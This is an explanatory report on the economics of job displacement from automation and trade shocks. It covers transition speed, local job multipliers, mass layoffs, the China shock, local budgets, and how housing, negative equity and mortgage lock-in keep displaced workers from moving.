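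Levy Yeyati estimated how strongly people respond to worse prospects using research on Americans who had been unemployed for at least six months in 2007–11. Ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits reduced their monthly chance of leaving the labour force from 9.3% by about half a percentage point. He assumed that a quarter of this response was permanent. Changing that fraction had little effect on the gain needed to justify the faster path.

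### How much productivity would have to rise

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of automation sooner. Levy Yeyati calculated how much productivity would have to rise by the end of the transition for those earlier benefits to cover the extra costs. The faster path breaks even in market output if the remaining automation produces a single, lasting 12.0% increase in productivity. Of that increase, 8.1 percentage points make up for work lost when people leave the workforce, and 3.8 make up for time spent searching for jobs and training.

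The threshold falls to 7.2% for welfare, which also counts the value of free time, childcare and other unpaid activities. Levy Yeyati valued these at 58% of the earnings that people give up when they leave the labour force, which cuts the loss from leaving from 8.1 points to 3.4. The 3.8-point loss from time spent in the queue stays the same, because he assigned no such value to that time.

He compared the thresholds with three estimates of AI's effect on productivity: 1.4%, based on the hours workers say it saves them, and 4.1% and 9.4%, based on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the 9.4% estimate passes the welfare test, and none passes the output test. But none of these estimates is based on AI taking over 35% of all work, so they may be the wrong comparison.

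Whether productivity rises enough depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace. Wages make up 60% of output in the model, so the work still to be automated costs about 19% of output (0.6 × 31.5%). As a rough calculation, productivity would rise by 7.2% if machines did that work for 38% less than people, including the cost of installing them, and by 12.0% if they did it for 63% less. AI that cost a small fraction of a worker's pay would reach both figures, while a technology only slightly cheaper than workers would reach neither.

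Cutting the transition again, from 4.4 years to 2.2, would require even larger gains, of 11.0% in welfare and 17.5% in output. Displaced workers may not come out ahead even when a test is passed, because the calculation gives a dollar gained by a firm's owners the same weight as a dollar lost by someone in the queue.

### The cost to other workers

Each displaced worker also makes other people wait longer for work. In the two-year example, suppose one extra person loses her job on the first day. She is first in the queue and finds work immediately, but the queue stays one person longer until it clears five years later. The people behind her lose a combined five years of work.

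In Levy Yeyati's model, displacing one more worker at the slow path's peak costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. Of that, 1.22 years come from the worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effect on others. Five years later, when the queue is shorter, the cost to others falls to 0.46 years, though partly because the model gives less weight to later losses. Doubling capacity would reduce the cost to others at the peak to 0.31 years, and halving capacity would raise it to 1.85.

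Employers do not normally pay this cost, so they may automate when demand for training and other help is highest, even if waiting would be better for society. Some economists see such costs as an argument for taxing automation. The French experiment with job-search help is evidence of such crowding, but job seekers there competed for vacancies, while workers in this model compete for training and other help.

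### How the result depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, and Levy Yeyati presents it as a set of scenarios. The share of work that automation will take over is also an assumption. The estimated value of time outside work comes from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours. Those applicants may value their time differently from people who have given up looking for work.

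| Assumption changed | Gain needed for welfare | Gain needed for output |
|---|---|---|
| None (main scenario) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Capacity twice as high | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Capacity half as high | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| Automation takes over 25% of work | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Automation takes over 45% of work | 9.9% | 17.4% |
| Time outside work worth 30% of lost earnings | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Time outside work worth 72% of lost earnings | 6.1% | 12.0% |

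Lower capacity can reduce the extra harm from faster job loss. The welfare threshold is 9.0% at half the main scenario's capacity but 7.6% at a sixth, because so many people already give up when job loss is slow that speeding it up adds fewer new losses. If capacity instead grew by 5% a year, the threshold would be 6.5%.

It is hard to say which scenario is closest to the United States. Federal programmes trained only 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, less than 1% of a peak of 4.5 million. But most displaced workers find jobs without formal training. Employers make tens of millions of hires each year, and nobody knows how many of those jobs could go to displaced workers.

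The model also puts all workers in one queue for courses and jobs, although bank tellers and welders rarely compete for the same ones. A wave of layoffs in one occupation could overwhelm the courses and jobs open to its workers even if there were plenty elsewhere. On the other hand, the model is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out any rise in demand for workers in the sector they move to, which automation might cause by making goods and services cheaper.

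### When adjustment waits for a new generation

How quickly people can move also depends on skill specificity, which is how far the skills used in one kind of work differ from those used in the rest of the economy. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that when skill specificity is high, established workers cannot easily move into the jobs a new technology creates. Pay in those jobs rises, which encourages young people to train for them, and the workforce changes only as one generation replaces another.

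They used US census records for men to compare two periods. In the early 20th century, electricity and assembly lines increased demand for machinists, toolmakers and other factory workers. From 1980, computers and communications technology increased demand for workers such as managers and scientists.

| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Information technology, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the jobs that benefited | Grew quickly from the start | Little relative growth until after 2000 |
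| Relative pay | Changed little | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Employment response of workers under 30 | 21% larger than that of older workers | 124% larger than that of older workers |
| Tasks in those jobs | Similar to those in other jobs | Very different from those in other jobs |

The last row is based on scores for how much manual, routine and cognitive work each occupation involved. A craftsman in 1900 could use many of his skills on the new machines, but few people in 1980 had jobs that involved anything like programming.

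Slower adoption of computers doesn't explain the difference, because pay for working with them rose years before employment did. If computers had simply spread more slowly than factory machinery, demand for people to work with them would also have grown slowly, and pay would not have risen so early. Easier training for the young in the early 1900s doesn't explain the difference either, because older men moved into factory work almost as readily.

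The evidence on skills is weaker. No comparable task descriptions exist for 1900, so Adão and colleagues assumed that occupations ranked in roughly the same order then as in 1980. They also acknowledge that they have not shown whether skill differences explain the whole gap between the two periods.

In the study's model, one worker in 36 leaves the workforce each year and a new one enters. At that rate it takes 25 years to replace half the workforce, so both of Levy Yeyati's paths would be too fast for a change that depended on new generations of workers. However, the study looks at who moves into growing occupations, not at what happens to people who lose their jobs. A displaced clerk who can't become a programmer may still find other work, probably at lower pay.

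In a 2025 summary, Adão and colleagues suggest that workers may adapt faster to AI than they did to computers, because people can use some AI tools with the skills they already have. That should help people who keep their jobs. For a translator whose clients have switched to software, it matters more whether her skills are useful in work that AI does not do.

### Slower job losses in practice

Germany's plan to stop using coal makes it possible to compare the cost of losing the same jobs at different dates. Germany had 9,960 coal-mining jobs in 2020, according to *Coal phase-out in 2030*, a summary from the German labour research institute IZA. Haywood, Janser and Koch (2021) estimated that ending coal use in 2030 instead of 2038 would raise the cost to workers by a third if the government did nothing to help them.

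So few job losses would hardly overload the national labour market. The likelier reason for the higher cost is age, since more miners would reach retirement before a 2038 closure than before an earlier one. The estimate is a projection, but it suggests that faster job loss can cost more even when few people are competing for work. In the published version, *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2024), unemployment accounts for only a small part of the total cost of losing a mining job.

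Germany's experience with industrial robots is one example of gradual change. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014, using the industries each area had at the start to predict how many robots it would gain. Each robot meant about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs, and new service jobs made up for the loss, although both estimates have wide margins of error.

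People who entered the labour market after 1994 account for just over half of the lost manufacturing jobs, and those already in manufacturing account for about a sixth. Existing manufacturing workers were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a different occupation, but less likely to find work at another plant. Young people in the affected areas were more likely to start in services and to have degrees.

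Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for 20 years. They compared workers in an industry that added many robots (at the 75th percentile) with workers in one that added few (at the 25th). The first group spent 171 more days with their original employer and lost less than 9% of one year's pay in total, too little to distinguish from zero. But machine operators lost about 41% of a year's pay.

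This fits the idea that slow change spares existing workers, but it is a weak test because the losses were so small. The estimates imply that robots removed about 2% of manufacturing jobs in the average area over two decades. Retirements alone could have absorbed that loss, and Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs.

Factors other than speed also mattered. Plants held on to about twice as many extra workers in areas where union membership was high, although those areas may have differed in other ways. In research that Acemoglu et al. (2025) review, the areas most exposed to robots lost employment overall in the United States but not in Germany, even though Germany had more robots per worker.

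### When a slow decline does more harm

In Levy Yeyati's model, people start looking for new work as soon as machines replace them. But when a trade declines slowly, workers may stay in it too long, as many hand-loom weavers did.

A 40-year-old might earn $50,000 in a trade where pay falls by $1,000 a year. She could move to another occupation that starts at $44,000 and pays $1,000 more with each year of experience. If each year she compares only that year's pay in the two jobs, she will stay until she is 46. By 65 she will have earned $108,000 less than if she had moved at 40.

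If she had instead been laid off at 40 and gone six months without pay before starting the new job, she would have ended up $74,000 better off than she did by waiting. But if so many others had been laid off at the same time that she went two years without pay, she would have ended up $27,000 worse off. A sudden layoff can therefore be better for a worker than a slow decline, but it can be worse when many people are laid off at once, because finding new work takes longer.

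Uncertainty about timing can also draw older people into a threatened occupation. In *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024), young workers avoid an occupation that might soon disappear, because they could be stuck with useless skills. Employers then have to pay more, which attracts older workers who expect to retire before the technology arrives and encourages those already there to stay. When the technology arrives, pay collapses.

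American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, followed roughly this pattern. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that their number fell from 421,983 in 1910 to 350,657 in 1920, before trucks had replaced most wagons. The entry rate of 30-year-olds dropped by about a third, while more older men joined. In five cities, teamsters' pay rose relative to pay in similar jobs from 1917 to 1919, then fell sharply in the 1920s. By 1930, 177,815 teamsters were left.

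The wartime economy may explain some of the rise in pay. The warning also helped somewhat, since there were 17% fewer teamsters to displace by 1920. But those who remained were older, and Cavounidis and colleagues found that young former teamsters were much more likely than older ones to become truck drivers.

A clear signal that job losses are coming may help people leave in time. Schwerdt (2011), in *Labor turnover before plant closure*, found that Austrian workers who left a closing plant up to six months early lost much less than those who stayed until the end. The early leavers may have been more employable anyway, because the 2008 version of the paper shows that they already earned more.

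A closure date set years ahead, as with German coal, gives people time to prepare and a clear signal that their jobs will end. The teamsters had time to prepare for trucks, but no date. Workers whose jobs AI might take over have no date either, and they may have less time, because software can spread much faster than trucks did.

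## What happens to a local economy that loses many jobs at once?

When many people lose their jobs at once, they compete for the same openings and take longer to find work. They also have less to spend, so people in other kinds of jobs, such as waiters and shop staff, can lose work too. Most estimates suggest that when an employer cuts ten jobs, the area eventually loses between three and sixteen others. A town can regain all of these jobs within 20 years while many of the people who lost them remain worse off.

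### How the loss spreads

When a factory lays off hundreds of people, local shops, restaurants and hairdressers lose sales. Some of these businesses then dismiss staff, who cut their own spending. The factory may also buy less from local suppliers, such as machine shops and haulage firms.

Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, describe two further effects of job gains that should also work in reverse. Firms near one another can share specialised suppliers, hire from the same pool of skilled workers and copy each other's ideas, so if a cluster shrinks, the remaining firms may become less productive. Job losses also make land and labour cheaper, which can attract new employers. But shops lose sales within weeks, while new employers may take years to arrive, so most of the damage from a sudden loss happens before they do.

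Automation should do less harm to suppliers than a factory closure. A factory that installs robots still makes its product, buys materials and pays property tax. The town mainly loses the wages, and the money the factory saves goes to owners and customers who may live elsewhere.

### The local multiplier

The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs gained or lost for each job gained or lost in an industry that sells outside the area. Such industries bring in money that residents spend on services such as haircuts and restaurant meals. Moretti (2010) estimated it from American census data for 1980 to 2000. In *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*, Moretti and Thulin (2012) report that each new manufacturing job in a city led to about 1.6 jobs in local services in the United States, but only about 0.5 in Sweden.

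A simple example shows how a multiplier arises. Suppose 1,000 factory workers lose their jobs, and each lost job removes enough spending to support 0.3 of a job in local services. The layoffs then cost 300 service jobs, those 300 cost another 90, those 90 cost another 27, and so on:

1,000 × (0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + …) = 1,000 × 0.3/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 430.

The multiplier is therefore 0.43. In practice the later rounds would probably be smaller, because service workers tend to earn less than factory workers and so have less spending to cut.

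If the town had 20,000 jobs before the layoffs, published estimates of the multiplier imply very different totals:

| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Other jobs lost | Total jobs lost | Share of the town's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Bartik and Sotherland, low end | 300 | 1,300 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | Moretti and Thulin, Sweden | 500 | 1,500 | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | Bartik and Sotherland, high end | 800 | 1,800 | 9% |
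| 1.6 | Moretti, United States | 1,600 | 2,600 | 13% |

Bartik and Sotherland report multipliers of 1.3 to 1.8, but they count the original job, so the table subtracts one. Their lower figures are probably a better guide to the United States, because they used more detailed industry data and separated short-run from long-run effects. The estimates depend heavily on the method. *Local multipliers in United States cities*, a replication of Moretti's study, reports 84 extra jobs per 100 with a different way of isolating changes in demand from outside the city. Yet van Dijk (2017) found 1.6 to 1.7 in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*.

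Better-paid jobs support more local work. Van Dijk found a multiplier of 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage jobs and no significant effect for low-wage ones. Moretti estimated a multiplier of 4.9 for high-tech jobs, but Bartik and Sotherland put the average at about 1, with values near 2 only in areas that already had many high-tech firms. So a town that loses 1,000 software engineers may lose more restaurants than one that loses 1,000 packers.

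Bartik and Sotherland also found larger multipliers in areas where fewer adults had jobs to begin with, so places that were already struggling may suffer the largest knock-on losses. The multiplier is smaller for the country as a whole, because some of the spending and workers move elsewhere.

### Large layoffs in Germany

Multiplier estimates come mostly from gradual changes over many years. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020) studied sudden job losses. In a 2017 draft, they identified 62 occasions between 1981 and 2004 when a large West German plant cut at least 500 jobs within a year. The average cut was about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of all employment in the district. These plants paid about 27% more than the average plant.

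For each district, the researchers found another with a similar mix of industries, ages and skills that had not had such a layoff. Employment in the two groups had grown at about the same rate for the previous four years. Afterwards they moved apart:

| Compared with similar districts | After four years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs in the district | −3.7% | −6.5% |
| Jobs at other firms | −1.4% | −4% |
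| Other firms' share of the lost jobs | 35% | 55% |

Other firms began to shrink only in the year after the layoff, which makes it less likely that a local slump had hit all the firms at once. The ten-year figures cover only 55 of the layoffs, but they suggest that the damage kept growing long after the original cut.

Lost spending explains part of the decline. Local services made up 54% of all employment and lost 1.4% of their jobs, which cut the district's total employment by about 0.76%. Dividing that by the original 1.9% gives a multiplier of 0.4. But firms that sold outside the district shrank more, by 3.5%, and those in the same broad industry as the plant shrank most. Gathmann and colleagues take this as a sign that nearby firms had benefited from one another. They found no clear link between the job losses and trade between industries, so shared skills and knowledge may have mattered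 more than lost orders. If so, a plant that automates but keeps its engineers may do less harm to nearby firms than one that cuts all kinds of jobs.

The people working in the district lost much less than the district itself. Four years later, they were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job than workers in similar districts. The workers the plant had dismissed were nearly 40 points less likely to be employed. They made up about 2% of the district's workers, but their losses were large enough to account for nearly all of the 0.8-point gap.

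Much of the remaining adjustment fell on people who would otherwise have come to work in the district, just as people who were never hired bore part of the loss in the shrinking occupations described earlier. Over four years, the number of people newly taking jobs in the district fell by the equivalent of 2.3% of its original employment. Just over half of those missing hires would have come from jobs in other districts, and the rest would have been people without jobs.

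Four years later, workers over 50 were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job than those in similar districts, while workers under 50 were about as likely to have one. Younger workers found jobs in other districts, but older workers rarely did. Many of the older workers could retire early on generous terms, so some may have left work willingly. Workers in countries without such schemes could fare worse.

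These results apply to very large layoffs. Gathmann and colleagues cite two studies of smaller closures that found no harm to other local firms, and they attribute the difference to the size of the loss. This fits the idea that concentrated job losses do more damage than scattered ones, but none of these studies compares job losses of the same size that happened at different speeds.

### Robots in American local labour markets

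The German layoffs had various causes, including mismanagement and moving production abroad. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) is the main American evidence on the effect of automation itself. It compared commuting zones, the areas within which Americans live and work. Like Dauth and colleagues' study of Germany, it predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area had at the start. Before 1990, the most exposed areas had followed similar trends to the others.

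One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to *Robots and Jobs*. If about 60% of people work, that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. An area with 50,000 workers that added 50 robots would lose about 165 jobs.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the loss at 5.6 workers per robot and gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points, so the published estimate is near the bottom of that range. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found no clear overall loss of jobs. The totals are hard to estimate partly because a comparison between places leaves out any benefit they all share, such as cheaper goods.

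Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study shows that automation can reduce total employment in an area, not just move people from factories to other work. They also found that this effect was separate from that of Chinese imports. But the robots arrived over many years, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen if many employers automated in the same year.

### What import competition did to places

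Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that areas more exposed to competition from Chinese imports lost factory jobs, and that other local employers did not hire enough people to make up for it. Imports from China to the United States rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. An area that made furniture or toys faced far more competition than one that depended on tourism, so the study compared commuting zones with different industries. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand.

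Economists use the "China shock", a surge in import competition, as a guide to sudden regional job loss because it was large, fast and concentrated in particular places, its main cause lay outside those places, and researchers have followed the results for nearly 20 years. No wave of automation with good data has all these features. Import competition differs from automation because imports can replace everything a factory makes and force it to close, while a factory with robots keeps producing and still needs some of its staff. The episode is more useful for judging how places and people cope with lost jobs than for predicting how many jobs machines will replace.

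In a 2021 study of how long the effects lasted, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that income per person had declined in the more exposed areas. In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to see whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who benefited when jobs returned.

The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a substantial but not extreme difference between areas. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

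| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | Slightly more than −1 |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 equaled about one in seven of the area's factory jobs. Total employment more than recovered, but only after 2010. The share of people with jobs did not recover, because the working-age population had also grown. By 2019 that population was about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, or 3% after allowing for earlier population trends.

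More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the overall growth in employment. Many of those who took the new jobs had been children in 2000 or had come from abroad, and they were more likely than existing workers to have a degree. Hardly any of the growth in services came from former factory workers changing jobs.

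By 2019, people in the affected areas who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were almost as likely to have a job as their counterparts elsewhere. However, they were more likely to have moved into industries that paid less, and those who started on low or middling pay were less likely to have reached the top third of earners. Autor and colleagues conclude that the places recovered but the workers did not. By the end of the period, factory workers were harmed more by having worse jobs than by having no job.

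The recovery may have depended on money from outside the area. Autor and colleagues raise the possibility that, as former factory workers retired, their Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance paid for more local health care, which created jobs for younger people. If so, a town whose displaced workers were mostly in their thirties might wait much longer for the same help.

Places also recover more easily if they have something else to sell. Autor and colleagues point to Boston, which built up medical research after losing its factories, and Pittsburgh, which moved from steel into health care, robotics and software. Both had major universities, which most industrial towns lack. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs to Chinese competition than the United States did because they were selling much more to China.

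### Do people leave, or stop looking?

Recent research finds that many people stay in areas that lose jobs and remain out of work. Economists had long expected people to leave. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) found that American workers did leave, and that unemployment returned to normal within several years.

The two findings are partly compatible, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for a job. Take a town with 10,000 adults where 500 people are laid off. Whether 500 job seekers then move away or simply give up, unemployment falls back to the same rate:

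| | Working | Looking for work | Unemployment rate | Share of adults working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 6,000 | 300 | 4.8% | 60% |
| Just after | 5,500 | 800 | 12.7% | 55% |
| If 500 job seekers move away | 5,500 | 300 | 5.2% | 58% |
| If 500 job seekers give up | 5,500 | 300 | 5.2% | 55% |

Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, followed individuals even if they moved away. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in someone's home area between 2007 and 2009, that person was more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to be working in 2015. If unemployment rose by five points more in one town than in another, its residents would be at least 1.5 points less likely to have a job in 2015. Employment fell more among older and lower-paid people, and moving away did little to reduce the average loss.

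An earlier version of Yagan's study, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, compared two million people who had worked for the same firms in different places. By 2014, people from the harder-hit half of areas were still 1 percentage point less likely to be employed, even though local unemployment rates had converged. Comparing workers from the same firms makes it less likely that this gap simply reflects weaker employers in the worst-hit areas.

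Recoveries may also have become slower. After the recession of the early 1990s, the gap in employment between hard-hit states and the rest closed in four years, according to Equitable Growth's *Why some parts of the United States will feel the effects*. At the end of 2015, more than six years after the Great Recession ended, the hard-hit states were still 2.2 million workers short. But weak migration is partly an older pattern. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that less educated people were already unlikely to leave after a downturn in the 1980s, and they note that declining cities in the Midwest and Northeast often took decades to lose many residents.

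Import competition seems to have made factory workers less likely to leave the area. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, the share with a job in another commuting zone by 2019 fell by 1.6 percentage points, while the share who had left manufacturing but still worked locally rose by 2.5 points. Cheaper housing and attachment to family and friends may have given them reasons to stay.

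Young Germans, by contrast, moved when a local plant cut jobs. Germany and the United States differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that each German layoff hit a single district, while Chinese imports hit many American towns with the same industries at once. A laid-off toolmaker gains little by moving to another town where toolmakers are also losing their jobs. Workers would face the same problem if AI displaced one occupation across the country in a few years.

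### Taxes and public services

Local governments lose revenue when people and businesses have less to spend. In the United States this directly affects schools, police and public transport, because local taxes cover much of their cost. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) measured the effect of Chinese import competition on 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007.

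Property tax supplies a little under a quarter of local governments' total revenue. Feler and Senses cite research finding that governments offset about 60% of a change in house prices by adjusting the effective tax rate. If prices fell by 10%, property tax revenue would therefore fall by about 4%, and the total budget by about 0.9%. Sales tax revenue would fall too, and homeowners would pay a higher property tax rate when many had lost income.

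For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, local spending per person fell by 7.7% on welfare, 6.8% on public housing, 2.4% on public transport and 0.9% on education, compared with areas that faced less competition. Feler and Senses point out that poorer households, which rely most on these services, were a growing share of the population. Spending on police and fire services did not change, but property crime rose by 3.5%. Schools had more students per teacher, partly because teenagers stayed in education longer as low-skilled jobs disappeared.

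Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, repeated the analysis and generally confirmed the results. They also found that much of the reduction was in spending on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and that governments ran down their cash and investments. Both choices protect day-to-day services for a while, but a government that has used up its reserves and put off repairs is less able to respond if the job losses continue.

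Automation might do less damage to local budgets than imports did, because a factory that automates and stays open still pays property tax. But the factory would not replace the sales tax its former workers used to pay, or support the value of their homes.

Grants from other governments, mainly the state, make up about 39% of local revenue, but Feler and Senses found that state and federal grants only partly covered the losses. Many grants follow formulas based on census figures for population and poverty, which can take years to reflect a wave of layoffs. State aid was weakest where the rest of the state was suffering too. A state can more easily support one town that has lost its main employer than 20 such towns, because widespread job losses also reduce the state's own tax revenue.

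## How does housing spread the loss and keep people from moving?

House prices can fall a long way when a local economy shrinks, because the houses remain after the jobs have gone. Lower rents help tenants who stay, but owners lose part of their wealth and may be unable to sell. If they also miss mortgage payments, their neighbours and lenders can lose money too.

### Why prices fall so far

Builders can add houses to a growing town within a year or two, but most houses in a shrinking town stay until they wear out. *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2005) argues that this makes decline very different from growth in reverse.

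In a hypothetical town with 10,000 houses, all occupied, a new house costs $200,000 to build, and each $1,000 off the price attracts another 50 households. If 1,000 more households want to live there, builders put up 1,000 houses and the price settles back at $200,000. If 1,000 fewer want to, the town still has 10,000 houses, and the price must fall by $20,000, or 10%, to fill them.

The example assumes that builders can get land and permission. Glaeser and Gyourko (2018) point out in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* that growth also raises prices where regulation restricts building, as in the San Francisco Bay Area.

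Glaeser and Gyourko's earlier paper followed 321 American cities from 1970 to 2000. In shrinking cities, real house prices fell a further 1.8% for each additional 1% of population lost in a decade, while in growing cities they rose only 0.23% for each additional 1% gained. In Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, at least two-thirds of single-family houses were worth less than they would have cost to build.

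These figures do not prove that a bad shock moves prices more than a good one, because population also responds to the shock. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) compares the two more directly, using each area's mix of industries to predict job growth in 215 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000. House prices and rents responded about equally to good and bad shocks of the same size, but population grew strongly after good shocks and hardly fell after bad ones.

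Notowidigdo's results still support the idea that housing remains after jobs disappear. He estimates that a 20% rise in house prices increases the amount of housing by 24%, while a 20% fall reduces it by only 7%. We can therefore be fairly confident that in a declining town, prices will fall a lot and few people will leave. It is less certain whether prices fall more in a bust than they rise in a boom.

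### Cheap housing and the decision to stay

Falling rents partly make up for falling wages. In Notowidigdo's data, a 1% drop in predicted employment lowered rents by about 0.8% and wages by about 0.5%, counting the effect of fewer people working. A tenant who earns $42,000 and spends a third of it on rent would lose about $220 a year in pay and save about $120 in rent.

That is decent compensation for someone who still has a job, but not for someone who has lost one. Even a 5% drop in predicted employment would cut this tenant's rent by only about $50 a month. With that cut, the clerical worker in the savings example could live on her savings for about five more days, but only once her landlord had lowered the rent.

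Public assistance also helps people stay. Spending on food stamps and income support rose by about 2.4% for each 1% fall in predicted employment. Notowidigdo concludes that these payments explain most of the difference in migration between workers with and without degrees. He estimates that moving costs are similar for the two groups. After a tenth of the population has left, he puts the cost for the next person to leave at roughly 17% of a year's income.

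That estimate may be too low. It assumes that a place does not become less pleasant to live in when jobs disappear, but Feler and Senses found that import competition led to cuts in local services. If people stay despite worse schools and more crime, moving must be harder than the model implies.

Cheap houses also attract people who do not depend on local wages, such as pensioners and people on benefits. Glaeser and Gyourko found that cities that shrank faster did worse in their share of graduates. The link almost disappeared when they accounted for house prices, which suggests that cheap housing was largely responsible. A town can therefore keep most of its population while becoming much poorer.

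Moving away can help the person who leaves but hurt those who remain. Howard (2017), in *The Migration Accelerator*, found that people moving into an American city greatly reduce its unemployment in the short term. He concludes that migration widens the gap between growing and struggling places, although economists have traditionally expected the opposite.

### Owners who owe more than the house is worth

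An owner has negative equity, or is "underwater", when she owes more on the mortgage than the house is worth. Suppose someone in the invented town bought a $200,000 house with a 5% deposit and still owes $190,000 when the price drops to $180,000. To sell and buy another home, she needs $10,000 for the lender, plus selling costs and a new deposit. The clerical worker's $5,000 in savings would not be enough.

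Gopalan, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *House Prices, Mortgage Debt, and Labor Mobility*, linked American credit and employment records and found that people with negative equity were 3.5 percentage points less likely to move in a given year. The effect was stronger among those short of cash. A larger mortgage relative to the house's value also slowed pay growth, especially for people who had been in their job a long time. These owners changed jobs more often within their own postal area, so they seem to have looked for work they could reach without selling.

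Earlier studies had mixed results on whether negative equity keeps people in place, but most recent ones find that it does. Negative equity is a particular problem after a sudden local shock, because the layoffs that give people a reason to leave also lower the value of their homes.

### Owners with a cheap mortgage

Owners with plenty of equity can still be reluctant to move if their mortgage rate is far below the current one. Most American mortgages have a fixed rate for up to 30 years, and borrowers usually have to repay the loan when they sell. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage was 7.21% in early December 2026, according to *Mortgage rates remain near 2026 high as 30-year rate stays at 7.21%* (Associated Press, 2026). Yet *FHFA’s Q2 National Mortgage Database* (McBride, 2026) reports that 49.1% of outstanding loans had rates below 4% in mid-2026.

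A borrower who owes $224,000 at 3.94%, with 21 years left, pays about $1,310 a month. The same loan at 7.21% would cost about $1,730. Moving to a house with the same size mortgage would cost her about $5,000 more a year, and a job elsewhere would have to pay at least that much more after tax to be worth taking. Economists call this deterrent to moving mortgage lock-in.

Fonseca and Liu (2024), in *Mortgage Lock-In, Mobility, and Labor Reallocation*, estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in the market mortgage rate relative to a borrower's own rate reduces moving by 9%, and by 16% in 2022–2024. They compared people who had taken out mortgages at different times. Some checks compared only people who had borrowed in different months of the same quarter, so differences between borrowers are unlikely to explain the result.

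Lock-in also affects moves to better jobs. In a 2023 draft, Fonseca and Liu used data from 2010 to 2018 to measure how borrowers responded when pay rose in counties 50 to 150 miles away. A typical rise (one standard deviation) increased moves out of the borrower's county by 0.25 percentage points among those with less to lose from giving up their mortgage. Among those with more to lose, the increase was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of these borrowers had not been laid off. A displaced worker has less pay to give up by leaving, so she might be more willing to lose her low-rate mortgage.

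*Unlocking Mortgage Lock-In* (Fonseca, Liu and Mabille, 2026) estimates that, nationally, lock-in from a temporary rise in rates reduces mortgage borrowers' moves by 25% and makes house prices 4.4% higher and rents 1.5% higher than they would otherwise be. Prices and rents are higher largely because people who would have moved to smaller homes stay where they are. *Rising Interest Rates, Mortgage Rate Lock, and House Price Fluctuations* (Katz and Minton, 2024) likewise found that owners with low mortgage rates hold out for higher prices and are less likely to switch to renting. In a town with heavy layoffs, lock-in could slow the fall in house prices for a while.

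A low-rate mortgage also helps someone who is out of work. The borrower in the example pays $420 a month less than she would at current rates, so her savings last longer, but she loses this advantage if she moves.

Other countries avoid much of this lock-in with different mortgage contracts. Marginal Revolution's *A Danish Fix for U.S. Mortgage Lock-in* (2026) explains that a Danish borrower can cancel her loan by paying the market price for the bond that funds it. If she borrows $500,000 at 3% and rates rise to 6%, she can pay off the debt for about $358,000. She would still pay the higher rate on her next mortgage, but she would need to borrow less.

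### Renters

Renters can move without selling a house or giving up a low mortgage rate. When American mortgage rates rose after 2021, people with mortgages moved less, but there was no matching fall among renters or people who owned their homes outright. Renters also don't lose housing wealth when local prices fall.

Renters who want to move still need money for a deposit, transport and the first month's rent, and a landlord in another city may refuse a tenant without a job. Rent is also likely to be higher where jobs are plentiful. A renter who loses her job may therefore be able to move only while she still has savings. If she stays and falls behind on rent, she could lose her home sooner than an owner would, because eviction is usually quicker than foreclosure, in which a lender takes and sells a house after missed mortgage payments.

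### Why owners stop paying

An owner might default because she cannot afford the payments, or because she no longer wants to pay for a house worth less than the loan, which economists call strategic default. In a third case, called double-trigger default, she has lost income and also owes more than the house is worth, but would have kept paying if only one of these had happened.

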